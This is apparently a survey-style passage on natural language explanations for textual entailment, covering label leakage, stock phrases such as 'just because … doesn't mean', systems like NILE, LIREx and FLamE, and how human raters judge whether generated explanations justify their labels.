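The frame is even easier to predict when the generator is given the label first, as in the predict-then-explain design. After "neutral", a phrase expressing doubt is likely whatever the pair is about, so the generator can learn to start one before using any information from the premise. Putting the label first is still common. Sun trains and tests models on outputs such as "Contradiction. The woman cannot be giving a sign and asleep at the same time." The phrase "cannot be … at the same time" is typical of explanations for that label.

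The way a model chooses words can then make a common phrase almost universal. Suppose that 20 of every 100 neutral explanations in the training data begin with "Just because", and that the other 80 begin in 40 different ways, each used twice. A model that has learned only these frequencies and always picks the most probable opening will begin every neutral explanation with "Just because". The effect is weaker in real generators because they also use the input, but Kumar and Talukdar did generate their explanations by always taking the most probable next word.

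Once the model has begun the frame, it can fill X with words from the premise, which fit grammatically after "Just because", and Y with words from the hypothesis, which fit after "doesn't mean". The result will often be true, for the reason given earlier, and it will sound like an explanation even if the model has not found the gap.

Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the human explanation alone, without the premise or the hypothesis. It was right for 96.83% of the SNLI test set, whereas guessing would be right about a third of the time. This label leakage shows that explanations for different labels hardly overlap in wording, so a generator that receives the label can rule out most of the phrases that people use for the other two.

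The figure doesn't show how much of the leakage comes from stock phrases. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" also points towards contradiction, but by giving a good reason. Later researchers have tried to correct their scores for leakage, and others have swapped label-specific templates to find inputs on which a model contradicts itself.

### What a model can write without the premise

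If stock phrases were enough for a correct explanation, a model could write one without the whole input. Camburu and colleagues tested this by training a generator that received only the hypothesis. Earlier work had shown that the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the SNLI label, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for each label. For example, "friends" is common in neutral hypotheses, "outdoors" in entailments and "nobody" in contradictions.

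On the first 100 test pairs, a hypothesis-only classifier got 66 labels right. The hypothesis-only generator scored 6.83 out of 100 for its explanations, with partial credit. So a model using the accidental cues in SNLI could usually predict the label but rarely explain it. Writing that embracing women need not be sisters requires information from the premise, which mentions two women embracing.

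A label is enough to suggest "just because … doesn't mean …", but filling the slots correctly depends on both sentences. Even with both sentences, the predict-then-explain model correctly explained only about 28 of the 80 pairs it labelled correctly, which was four times as many as the hypothesis-only generator. The comparison used 100 pairs and small networks from 2018, so it is weak evidence of how much current models depend on the premise.

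### One generator for each label

Kumar and Talukdar argue that writing the explanation before the label does not solve the problem. To explain the correct label, the first network has to infer it, and the wording of the explanation reveals it to the second network. The second network can predict "neutral" from the phrase "just because" without using the rest of the explanation.

The NILE system generates an explanation for each possible label before choosing a label. It uses three copies of the language model GPT-2, one fine-tuned on entailment pairs, one on neutral pairs and one on contradictions. Each copy writes an explanation for every new pair, and another model, RoBERTa, reads the pair with all three explanations and scores the labels. In one example, a white dog jumps to catch a toy, and the hypothesis is that an animal is jumping to catch an object. The entailment generator wrote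 "A dog is an animal." The neutral generator wrote "The object may not be a toy", and the contradiction generator wrote that a dog cannot jump for a toy and an object simultaneously, which is false because a toy is an object.

A generator trained only on neutral pairs will write as if every pair were neutral. The paper's appendix prints explanations for ten pairs. The neutral generator used "just because" with "doesn't mean" or "does not mean" for four of them, none of which was neutral. These examples may not be typical, but they show what happens when a generator has no way to reject its label.

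The design therefore depends on RoBERTa to reject bad explanations. Kumar and Talukdar saw that it might recognise from the wording that an explanation was meant to support entailment, then check only whether the pair was an entailment, ignoring the explanation's content. To prevent this, they added explanations from other pairs with the same label to the training data, and trained RoBERTa to score each pair's own explanation higher.

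They then tested the system by replacing each explanation with a random one written for the same label. In one version without the extra training, validation accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content of the explanations had hardly mattered. With the extra training, the same version's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, about the level of guessing. RoBERTa now depended on whether the explanation fitted the pair. But the extra training did not change the generators, which still wrote stock phrases for whichever label they were assigned.

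Current language models have this problem even without a separate generator for each label. For *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng gave four Llama and Qwen models 500 pairs and asked them to explain each of the three labels. The instructions let a model abstain if it could not reasonably justify a label. Three of the models explained an average of 3.00 labels per pair and the fourth explained 2.87, while human annotators had explained 1.76. The comparison is uneven because the humans explained only labels they had chosen, while the models had to decide whether to refuse. But the option to refuse made little difference. The researchers found only 17 notes in which the larger Llama model said no explanation was possible, compared with 4,022 explanations.

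### Hiding the label from the generator

Zhao and Vydiswaran tried to remove the cause by not giving the generator a label. Their system, LIREx, works in four steps:

1. A marking model reads the pair together with one of the three labels and marks the words in the hypothesis that matter for that label. It does this for each label in turn.
2. One GPT-2 generator reads the pair, with the marked words in square brackets but without the label, and writes an explanation for each set of marks.
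3. A selector, which is an ordinary NLI classifier, estimates the label from the pair and picks the corresponding explanation.
4. A final classifier reads the pair and the chosen explanation and predicts the label.

The marking model still sees the label, and different labels can lead to different marks, so the label is not completely hidden. But the generator no longer has to write a sentence supporting a named label.

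Zhao and Vydiswaran compare three systems on a pair whose premise describes families waiting in line at an amusement park for their turn to ride. The hypothesis is that people are waiting to see a movie, and the correct label is contradiction. The table gives each system's explanation for each label, some of them shortened or reworded.

| Label used | NILE | LIREx, generator sees the label | LIREx, label hidden |
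|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "People are waiting to see a movie at an amusement park." | Families standing in a line must be there to watch a film. | The people in the line are not there for a film. |
| Neutral | Some amusement-park rides are not movies. | Nothing shows that the line is for a film. | "Amusement park and movie are not the same." |
| Contradiction | People cannot wait for a ride and a movie at the same time. | People are waiting either for a ride or for a movie. | People are waiting either for a ride or for a movie, but not both. |

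Both systems that saw the entailment label produced false explanations. When the label was hidden, the explanation agreed with the correct label instead. It was more truthful, at least on this pair.

The improvement in relevance is smaller. "Amusement park and movie are not the same" is true, but an amusement park could have a cinema, so the difference does not show that these people aren't waiting for a film. They aren't waiting for one because, according to the premise, they are waiting to ride. Zhao and Vydiswaran still count all three explanations in the last column as reasonable.

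In another trial on the same pair, they marked one hypothesis word at a time and judged whether each explanation was valid. With "movie" marked, the generator wrote that just because families are waiting in line at an amusement park "doesn't mean they are waiting to see a movie", so it used the stock phrase even without the label. They judged this explanation valid, along with "Families implies more than one person", which has no bearing on whether the families are waiting for a film. They seem to have treated "valid" as meaning little more than "true".

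To measure the damage bad explanations do, the LIREx paper trained the final classifier on the selected explanations, then gave it one of each pair's three explanations at random. It ran this test with LIREx's own explanations and with NILE's, using the same architecture for both.

| Explanations | SNLI test, selected | SNLI test, random | Matched MultiNLI, selected | Matched MultiNLI, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
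| NILE's | 91.46% | 85.58% | 79.48% | 72.01% |
| LIREx's | 91.80% | 91.55% | 79.51% | 79.51% |

Zhao and Vydiswaran conclude that LIREx produces fewer misleading explanations, so even a random one is relevant. The large drop for NILE suggests that explanations written for the wrong label can mislead a classifier, but the tiny drop for LIREx is harder to interpret. Their baseline, which received no explanations, also scored 91.55%, so a random LIREx explanation did no harm but apparently didn't help either. If the three explanations for a pair are similar, or if the classifier relies mostly on the pair itself, accuracy will stay the same whether or not any explanation justifies the label.

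The paper's "relevance" score doesn't settle the question either. Two annotators read 100 explanations from each dataset and judged whether each contained the information in the marked words. On the SNLI test set, LIREx scored 97 and NILE 84. But an explanation of the form "Just because P doesn't mean H" repeats the whole hypothesis, so it would always pass. The comparison also favoured LIREx, because the annotators checked its explanations against the words LIREx itself had marked, and NILE's against words highlighted by people, which NILE never used.

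### Naming the kind of reasoning

A more recent approach tells the model what kind of reason to look for. *LITEX* (Hong and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations into eight types. Six rely on the text, including Semantic (the meanings of words are related), Logical Structure Conflict (two things cannot both hold) and Absence of Mention (the hypothesis adds something that the premise doesn't mention). The other two rely on world knowledge, one on everyday facts and the other on customs and typical behaviour.

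An annotator applied these types to 3,108 human explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one type, although they all supported the same label. One stock phrase per label therefore leaves out much of the variety in how people reason. Still, the types are related to the labels, since Absence of Mention occurs mostly in neutral pairs and Logical Structure Conflict mostly in contradictions. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) extends the analysis to two more NLI datasets, in which annotators also disagree about the labels.

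In the generation experiment, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B received each pair with its label and wrote several explanations. In one condition, they received nothing else. In another, they first predicted which words to highlight, much as the e-SNLI workers had done. In the third, they received descriptions and examples of the eight types and wrote explanations to match them.

Highlights barely changed how close GPT-4o's explanations were in meaning to human ones. Their average similarity to the closest human explanation (1 would be identical) was 0.556 without help, 0.554 with highlights and 0.608 with the types. The types also raised the other two models' scores. The weak effect of highlights fits the history of e-SNLI, where highlighting also failed to keep workers from using stock phrases. Highlighting "sisters" shows a writer which word needs attention, but not whether to discuss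 its meaning, a fact about families or something missing from the premise.

These scores measure likeness to human explanations, which can also fail to justify their labels. In one entailment pair, the premise describes a person standing outside working a steel apparatus, with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that a person is near a pile of coconuts. One annotator wrote, "A person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside." That may be true, but the inference runs in the wrong direction, from being near the coconuts to being outside. With the types in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote that "Standing outside implies proximity to the objects on the ground", including the coconuts. This inference runs in the right direction, but the claim is false, because a person can stand outside and be nowhere near them. Hong and colleagues describe the generated sentence as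 capturing the essence of the human one.

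## Do generated explanations help a classifier by their content or their wording?

Generated explanations may help a classifier get more labels right even if they don't give good reasons. The classifier may only have learned, for example, that "not know" goes with neutral. The LIREx test with random explanations could not show whether content or wording helped, because the classifier it tested did just as well with no explanations at all.

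### Explanations that lowered accuracy

In early experiments, generated explanations often made classifiers worse. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used HANS, a set of NLI pairs based on 118 sentence templates. The pairs expose models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. They wrote a matching explanation for each template to create e-HANS. One pair has the premise "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist", the hypothesis that the psychologist saw the essayist, and the explanation "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist." When the hypothesis does not follow, the explanation contains "we do not know".

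In one study, one BERT model learned to write explanations and another learned to choose a label from the sentence pair and the explanation. On familiar words and templates, with 16 training examples per template, the generated explanations scored above 90 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference explanations (BLEU). Yet the classifier was always less accurate than one trained without explanations. Its accuracy rose sharply when it received the reference explanations at test time, so it could use explanations, but not the generated ones.

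Many of those explanations mentioned people or places that were not in the input. With unfamiliar vocabulary, 99% of BERT's explanations did so, and about 60% still did after extra training on e-SNLI. One premise was about chaplains near a singer who needed an author. BERT wrote about psychologists, a musician and strategists, and ended with "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer." The correct label was entailment, so the label cue was wrong as well as the content. (Zhou and Tan report that the phrase never appeared where the reference lacked it, but this example and two others in their paper contradict that.)

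Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, found a similar drop on e-SNLI. GPT-2 generated the explanations, and BERT classified each pair with its explanation. BERT scored 89.8% without explanations, 99.3% with human ones and 84.4% with generated ones. Further training on generated explanations raised the last score only to 86.6%.

Three of the researchers rated a sample and found valid reasoning in 67% of GPT-2's explanations, compared with 77% of the human ones. But they found new information in only about 2%. BERT already had the pair as input, so an explanation that only rearranged the pair's words could justify the label and still be of little use to the classifier, while an invalid one could mislead it.

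Kunz and colleagues compared two explanation generators on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one trained only to write explanations and the other trained to predict labels too. They found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the first generator's explanations and 10.7% of the second's, but BERT did about equally well with either (46.0% and 46.8%, up from 33.8% without explanations). One question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts, and one of the wrong options was "painful memories". The second generator wrote, "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." Kunz and colleagues suggest that even this could help by hinting at a better answer such as "embarrassed", though they did not test the idea.

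### One explanation for every label

Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023), in *FLamE*, got better results by training the classifier to expect bad explanations. Their system, also called FLamE, is meant for tasks with few labelled examples. It had 16 training pairs per label, and it works in four steps:

1. GPT-3, fine-tuned on the training pairs and their human explanations, writes one explanation for each possible label of a new pair.
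2. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reads the pair with one of these explanations and fills in a blank with "yes", "no" or "maybe", giving each word a score.
3. It repeats this for the other explanations.
4. The label with the highest single score wins.

In the paper's example, men are playing frisbee in the woods, and the question is whether a group is playing. The explanation for "true" is "Men are playing a game of frisbee," the one for "false" is "Frisbee is not a type of game," and the one for "maybe" is "The men might be playing a game."

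Write x for the pair, eₖ for the explanation written for label k, and f(y | x, eₖ) for RoBERTa's score for label y after reading both. The predicted label is

ŷ = argmax over y of [ max over k of f(y | x, eₖ) ].

Three labels and three explanations give nine scores. In training, RoBERTa minimises

L = −Σₖ log p(y* | x, eₖ),

where y* is the correct label. It therefore learns to answer correctly even when it reads an explanation for a wrong label. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that bad explanations could be informative too. If the best case for "false" is that frisbee isn't a game, then "false" is probably wrong. Finally, they combined this classifier with a version that reads no explanations, to make sure that the premise and hypothesis counted.

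| System | e-SNLI accuracy | e-HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without explanations | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci without explanations | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| FLamE, explanations from GPT-3 Babbage | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| FLamE, explanations from GPT-3 Davinci | 84.3% | 71.9% |
| FLamE, human explanations | 94.5% | 100.0% |

The GPT-3 model Davinci has about 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for Babbage. Davinci's explanations raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 5.7 points over the best system without explanations, while Babbage's did not help. The gain on e-HANS was small, and a later version of Davinci, given examples in its prompt but no explanations, scored 85.7% there, higher than FLamE.

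Zhou and colleagues take the high scores with human explanations as a sign that explanations contain useful information. The explanations do, but part of that information is the label itself, which human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal.

### Poor reasons in the right wording

The three authors then graded Davinci's explanations for 20 examples in each condition. They asked whether each explanation supported the correct label, whether it showed a valid understanding of the premise, and whether its wording suited the label GPT-3 was supposed to explain. Their agreement was 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These are the results for e-SNLI:

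| What GPT-3 received | Supports the correct label | Valid grasp of the premise | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label | 45.0% | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| A wrong label | 15.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| No label | 55.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

Even when GPT-3 was given the correct label, fewer than half of its explanations supported that label, though almost all sounded as if they did. Without a label, 80% of its explanations showed a valid understanding of the premise and 55% supported the correct label. So about a quarter of these explanations got the premise right without giving a reason for the label, which is close to the "true but irrelevant" case. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 examples.

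The explanations written without a label got the best grades for support, but they were the least useful to RoBERTa. With them, FLamE scored 73.3% on e-SNLI, 11 points lower than with one explanation per label and lower than RoBERTa's score without explanations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that having several explanations makes a strong signal for the true label more likely.

The FLamE paper concluded that label cues accounted for much of the explanations' benefit to the classifier. FLamE gets an explanation for every label of every pair, so if GPT-3 always wrote "not know" for neutral and "implies" for entailment, every pair would come with the same cues, and they couldn't help RoBERTa choose. Cues can only help if GPT-3 sometimes uses the wrong ones, and does so more often when the label is wrong. The grades show this pattern, with suitable wording in 95% of explanations for correct labels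 and 75% for wrong ones.

An e-HANS pair shows how an explanation's wording can help a classifier even when the explanation misstates the premise. The premise is "if the musician lay, the programmer performed", the hypothesis is that the programmer performed, and the correct label is neutral. When prompted to explain the label "entailment", GPT-3 wrote that the musician lay if the programmer performed, and then "we do not know whether the programmer performed." The first half reverses the premise, but the second half contains the cue for neutral. FLamE labelled this pair correctly, and RoBERTa without explanations did not.

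In this case the wording indicates which label GPT-3 favours for the particular pair, and that label can be right even when the stated reason is nonsense. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe part of FLamE's gain as knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Their error analysis fits this account. GPT-3 had handled "not know" correctly in all of the e-HANS pairs that only FLamE labelled correctly, compared with 15% of those that only the version without explanations labelled correctly.

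### Replacing the content

To test the role of cues, Zhou and colleagues changed the explanations at test time. In one test, they replaced nouns and "-ing" verbs at random, so that "The man is smiling, not frowning" might become "The sailor is creating, not working". In the other, they replaced each explanation with one from a different example with the same label.

| Change to the explanations | e-SNLI predictions that changed | e-HANS predictions that changed |
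|---|---|---|
| Random nouns and "-ing" verbs | 4.5% | 0% |
| Explanations from another example | 7.5% | 11.5% |

They consider these effects small and conclude that the cues are essential to the predictions, though they acknowledge that RoBERTa may use other signals. But, as with LIREx, stable predictions are weak evidence, because RoBERTa still receives the premise and hypothesis, and half of the combined system receives no explanation.

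The effect of substituting explanations is better judged against the effect of having them at all. FLamE and RoBERTa without explanations differed in whether they were right on 12.2% of e-SNLI pairs and 9.2% of e-HANS pairs. The explanations probably account for less than this, since two separately trained models would differ on some pairs anyway. Compared with 12.2%, the 7.5% change from substituting explanations on e-SNLI is not small. On e-HANS, substituting explanations changed more predictions than having explanations seems to have.

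The noun and verb test on e-HANS is the best evidence that classifiers use cues in an explanation's wording. Explanations made some difference there, but scrambling their nouns made none. This isn't surprising, because every neutral reference explanation in the dataset contains "not know". Replacing one explanation with another could still change predictions, because the new one might contain "not know" when the old one did not.

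The case is weaker on e-SNLI, where the wording varies more. After the noun and verb replacements, the highest score came from an explanation for a different label 45.2% of the time, even though the final prediction rarely changed. RoBERTa's scores were therefore sensitive to the content. The replacements also left most other verbs and all the adjectives in place, so some of the original content remained.

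These tests kept the wording and changed the reason. Nobody ran the opposite test on FLamE, which would keep the reason and change the wording. For the pair about two embracing women who may or may not be sisters, the possibilities look like this:

| Explanation | Gives a reason for neutral | Has a neutral cue |
|---|---|---|
| "Just because two women embrace doesn't mean they are sisters." | Yes | Yes |
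| "Friends embrace too." | Yes | No |
| "Just because two men wear hats doesn't mean they are brothers." | No | Yes |
| "The women are holding packages." | No | No |

A classifier would be using the reason an explanation gives if "Friends embrace too" helped it as much as the "just because" sentence did, and the cue in the wording if the sentence about hats helped as much.

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, came closer to the missing test by telling four language models not to reveal or hint at the label in their explanations. They then trained four BERT-type classifiers on 840 e-SNLI pairs, with and without explanations. GPT-4o mini's explanations raised average accuracy by as much as 19.4 points, and Gemma 2's by 8.7. Human explanations beat GPT-4o mini's by another 9.6 points, but their writers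 were not told to hide the label.

This suggests that explanations can help without an obvious cue, but instructing a model not to hint at the label does not guarantee that its explanations won't. It is also hard to explain why one sentence entails another without revealing that it does. When larger language models were given the same explanations without being trained on them, their accuracy mostly did not improve. These models may have had less room to improve, or the trained classifiers may have learned to use a pattern in the explanations that was not a reason for the label.

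### Learning to write explanations

Explanations can also help a classifier that doesn't receive them as input. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, trained models to write a label and then an explanation, in the form "No it is neutral because …". Because the label comes before the explanation, any benefit has to come from training.

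The benefit was large on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. The three-billion-parameter model T5-3B improved from 74.9% to 81.8% on the first of its three parts, and from 57.9% to 74.8% on the last. Results on HANS were mixed. On one part, T5-3B fell from 38.6% to 17.1%, while another model, T0, rose from 24.3% to 53.9%.

Kavumba and colleagues argue that writing explanations keeps a model from relying on the accidental word cues in SNLI. They trained T0 on e-SNLI hypotheses without the premises, so it could use only those cues. It scored 63.7% when trained to give only labels, but 33.1%, no better than guessing, when trained to write explanations as well.

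They also checked whether the explanations had to be about the pair, by replacing them in training with unrelated text:

| Text that T0 learned to write after the label | Accuracy on e-SNLI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% |
| The original explanation | 91.6% |
| A sentence from a book, similar to the input | 59.1% |
| A sentence from a book, unlike the input | 0.04% |
| Random characters | 21.0% |
| Random words | 0.00% |

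The score of zero is weaker evidence for content than it first appears, because guessing would give about 33%. The model more likely stopped producing usable labels than merely lost a source of information. Training on text that a model can't predict from its input seems to damage the whole answer. This may also have affected the test without premises, where the model had to write explanations that often depended on a sentence missing from its input.

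Kavumba and colleagues compared explanations with sentences from books, which they chose to avoid picking an explanation that happened to fit. Their experiment shows that explanations are better training material than unrelated text, but it doesn't show whether the reasons in them matter. A fairer comparison would use real explanations from other pairs with the same label. These would have similar wording but give reasons that don't apply to the pair being classified.

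### Explanations inside a prompt

Larger language models can use explanations without training, as part of the examples in a prompt. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) applies FLamE's idea this way. Each prompt contains eight solved examples with an explanation for every possible label, and the model then explains every label for a new pair before choosing one. GPT-4o did not benefit on SNLI, where it scored 90.95% with plain examples and 90.25% with this method. On the first part of Adversarial NLI, its score rose from 70.67% to 77.40%, compared with 75.58% when the prompts explained only the correct label.

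The gains came mostly on datasets designed to keep models from relying on surface patterns, so label cues are less likely to explain the gains. But the method also makes the model write more before it answers, and Honda and Oka did not test equally long explanations that gave bad reasons.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) did try bad reasons in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* They prompted four models from 2024 with six solved examples and varied the source of the explanations. On e-SNLI, the models averaged 72.4% without explanations and 72.6% with human ones. Explanations from GPT-4o mini lowered the average to 70.1%, and those from o3-mini lowered it to 60.8%. Explanations helped much more on other tasks. On true-or-false logic expressions, those from o3-mini raised accuracy from 67.1% to 91.6%.

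When the researchers shuffled explanations among the e-SNLI examples, accuracy fell by 10.6 points for human explanations and 16.2 for GPT-4o mini's. These drops suggest that content matters, but two other differences could have contributed to them. The researchers compared the shuffled prompts with prompts whose examples they had selected using a measure of faithfulness, so the examples may have differed as well as the explanations. Shuffling can also pair an example with an explanation written for a different label. A neutral example might then contain "cannot be … at the same time", which is the wrong wording as well as the wrong reason. FLamE's substitutions kept the label the same, which may partly explain why they lowered accuracy less.

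*FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) looked at the quality of explanations rather than their relevance to one example. The method collects a model's mistakes, groups similar ones and picks a typical mistake from each group. A person explains what went wrong and revises the explanation until it leads the model to correct its answer. GPT-4o mini then condenses 4 to 11 of these explanations into general advice, which goes at the start of every new prompt.

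The study tested 11 models on counterfactual questions, school mathematics and instruction following. Compared with asking the model to reason step by step, advice based on verified explanations raised accuracy by an average of 8.95 points, while advice based on unverified explanations lowered it by 3.77 and advice based on correct solutions alone lowered it by 0.67. The explanations also differed in source, since people wrote the verified ones and GPT-4o mini wrote the unverified ones. Verification also showed only that an explanation changed the model's answer, which it could do without being a good reason.

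Still, label cues probably did not cause this gain, because the advice applies to new questions with different answers and GPT-4o mini had reworded it. The rewording mattered. When Avsian and colleagues put the verified explanations into the prompt as written, accuracy fell by an average of 2.04 points, even though each explanation had corrected the mistake it was written for.

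## How often do people find that a generated reason fails to support its label?

A classifier can benefit from explanations that give poor reasons, so its accuracy doesn't show how often the reasons support the label. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge. Their answers vary widely even on one dataset, e-SNLI, where one result implies that about 1% of explanations fail and another that about 65% do. These results come from different models, but the people judging them were also asked different questions.

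The truck pair, in which a man leaning over a pickup truck entails that a man is touching a truck, shows how much the question matters. Here is how a careful rater might judge two explanations:

| Question for the rater | "A pickup truck is a truck." | "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck implies a man is touching a truck." |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes | Usually |
| If it is true, does the label follow? | No | Yes |
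| How many of the required reasons does it give? | One of two | None, if templates don't count |
| Does it add anything to the two sentences? | Yes | No |

A rater who answers only the question about whether the label follows will accept the template and reject the useful fact.

### Counting the required reasons

Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, scoring each one k/n if it gave k of the n required arguments. "A pickup truck is a truck" would score one half because it gives one of two required arguments. Their predict-then-explain model scored 34.68%, counting only the 80 pairs it labelled correctly.

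The two explain-then-predict models did better. The simpler one scored 49.8%. The other scored 64.27% with attention, a mechanism that lets the generator use individual words from both sentences.

The order of label and explanation may not be the main cause of this improvement. Attention added more than 14 points without changing the order. The researchers also chose the predict-then-explain model's settings for label accuracy, but chose the other two models' settings for how well those models predicted human explanations.

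On BLEU, which measures word overlap, the predict-then-explain model and people both scored about 22.5. The explain-then-predict models scored 24.14 and 27.58, so BLEU ranked the three models correctly but placed two of them above people. The human score is low because two good explanations of the same pair can share few words.

Hand grading can also be too generous. In the example of the doctor and her assistant reading medical manuals, the hypothesis was that a man is eating a sandwich. One of the three models explained the contradiction with "A man is not a woman," which received full marks. But the premise doesn't give the assistant's sex, so the explanation doesn't rule out that the man is the assistant.

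### "Does the explanation justify the answer?"

Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) observed in *e-ViL* that researchers working on images and text had all used different rating rules, so their results could not be compared. They proposed a common procedure in which raters first do the task themselves. The raters then see a human explanation and a generated one, without knowing which is which, and say whether each justifies the answer. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as two thirds, "weak no" as one third and "no" as 0.

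The result is an average grade, which is easy to mistake for the percentage of explanations that were good. A score of 50 could mean that half the explanations were perfect and half were worthless, or that raters found all of them middling.

Kayser and colleagues tested four models on three datasets, using 300 correctly answered items for each model on each dataset. The best model's explanations received an average rating of 68.5, compared with 79.3 for human explanations. On their image version of e-SNLI, BLEU correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.12 to 0.14.

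Raters could also tick an explanation's shortcomings on a list, and two later studies kept the main question but changed the list. *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations* (Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues, 2021) studied how well a small T5 model could apply what it had learned from e-SNLI to working out whom or what a gap in a sentence refers to, and to spotting and explaining nonsensical statements. *FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) tested a larger T5 model on NLI pairs that contain sarcasm, similes, metaphors or idioms.

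| Shortcoming on the form | Kayser and colleagues | Yordanov and colleagues | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient justification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrue to the image or text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes no sense | Yes | Yes | No |
| Irrelevant to the task | No | Yes | No |
| Too trivial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Violates common sense | No | No | Yes |
| Too verbose | No | No | Yes |

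Only one of the three forms let raters say that an explanation was irrelevant. On the other two, raters would probably have marked a true but irrelevant explanation as "insufficient justification".

In the study by Kayser and colleagues, insufficient justification was the most common complaint for every model, at 23% to 26%. The best model described images more accurately than the others, with fewer complaints that its explanations were untrue (15.9%, compared with 20.4% to 25.0%), but it did no better on justification, at 25.0%.

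Yordanov and colleagues evaluated eight versions of their model on 100 examples from each task and kept the examples with correct labels. "Irrelevant to the task" made up 2.5% to 10.6% of the raters' marks on the gap-filling task and 8.9% to 18.1% on the nonsense task. "Insufficient justification" was usually much more common.

These figures may understate irrelevance because the rating options overlap. In one gap-filling example, the model had to decide whether a blue or a red car was very expensive. It correctly chose blue and explained, "Red is a different color than blue." A rater could fairly call this irrelevant, insufficient or trivial. The same is true of "A library is not a hospital", which three versions gave as the reason it makes no sense to rush an accident victim to a library. That sentence draws the right contrast but doesn't explain why the victim needs a hospital.

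Under the raters' instructions, restating a statement did not count as explaining it. But when Yordanov and colleagues inspected the correct explanations on the nonsense task, they found only repetitions of the sensible statement and negations of the nonsensical one, such as "One cannot insert his thumb into the car ignition switch." Only 2.7% to 5.2% of the marks on that task were "too trivial," so the raters seem to have accepted many restatements anyway.

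A quality check may also have affected the scores. In each group of ten examples, raters had to give "yes" or "weak yes" to at least 90% of the human explanations and at most 80% of the generated ones. This rule was meant to keep raters critical, but it can widen the measured gap between human and generated explanations.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared two versions of the same model on 200 pairs. For the version trained on 366,603 examples from e-SNLI, average scores ranged from 34.2 for sarcasm to 60.9 for idioms. For the version trained on only 7,035 examples from their own dataset, they ranged from 80.2 to 85.3. GPT-3 drafted the explanations in the smaller dataset, and experts corrected them and checked that they did more than fill a simple template.

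Raters more often called the e-SNLI version's explanations too trivial, and many followed the pattern "if A then not B". To explain why life in a camp can't both energize and wilt a man, it wrote, "If the camp life energized him, then he is not wilted." The other version explained what the two verbs mean. Better labels can't account for the whole improvement, because on similes the two versions labelled 61.2% and 62.8% of pairs correctly, but their explanations scored 43.6 and 84.9. Only one version had trained on figurative language, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding templates and how much from training on figurative language.

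### GPT-3 and human explanations

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, asked raters the same question about models that had seen at most 48 examples with explanations. Raters judged 360 correctly labelled items for each model on each of four tasks. GPT-3's explanations averaged 51 out of 100, and human explanations averaged 76.

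One of the tasks, judging whether a social media post is offensive, inflates both GPT-3's overall average and the human average. The reference explanation for every inoffensive post is "This post does not imply anything offensive." The models learned to copy this sentence, which only restates the label, and GPT-3 scored 92.7 on these posts. Counting only the offensive posts in that task would lower GPT-3's overall average to about 46 and the human average to about 73.

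On e-SNLI, the scores depended heavily on the label:

| Who wrote the explanations | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, smallest version | 15.6 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 27.1 | 46.8 | 50.9 |
| GPT-3 | 27.1 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| People | 63.5 | 87.9 | 82.5 |

People also found entailment the hardest label to explain, because the explanation has to show support for the whole hypothesis. GPT-3 did best on neutral pairs, where it is enough to point out one detail the premise doesn't support. Its average over the three labels was 42.4, close to the 45% of GPT-3 explanations that supported the correct label in the small FLamE sample.

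The smallest T5 model labelled 79.2% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, but its explanations scored only 16.7 on average. GPT-3 labelled fewer pairs correctly (65.4%) but explained its correct labels far better.

### Explanations that lead to a wrong label

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) reports the result that seems to imply a failure rate of about 1%. Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual if it is grounded in the input, and consistent if a person reading it would conclude that it entails the model's prediction.

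Researchers gave InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, 32 solved e-SNLI examples and asked it to label new pairs and then explain its answers. They judged 98.8% of the explanations consistent, meaning that the explanation entailed the label the model gave. But only 62.0% of the labels were correct. Even if every inconsistent explanation came with a wrong label, more than a third of the explanations must have entailed a wrong label.

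Consistency measures whether an explanation supports the label the model chose. A false statement or a stock phrase can do that. In the example of the hooded men, "The premise does not say whether the men are posing" supports the label "neutral", although the men are facing a camera. InstructGPT wrote its explanation after its label, so it could score high just by supporting the label it had already given.

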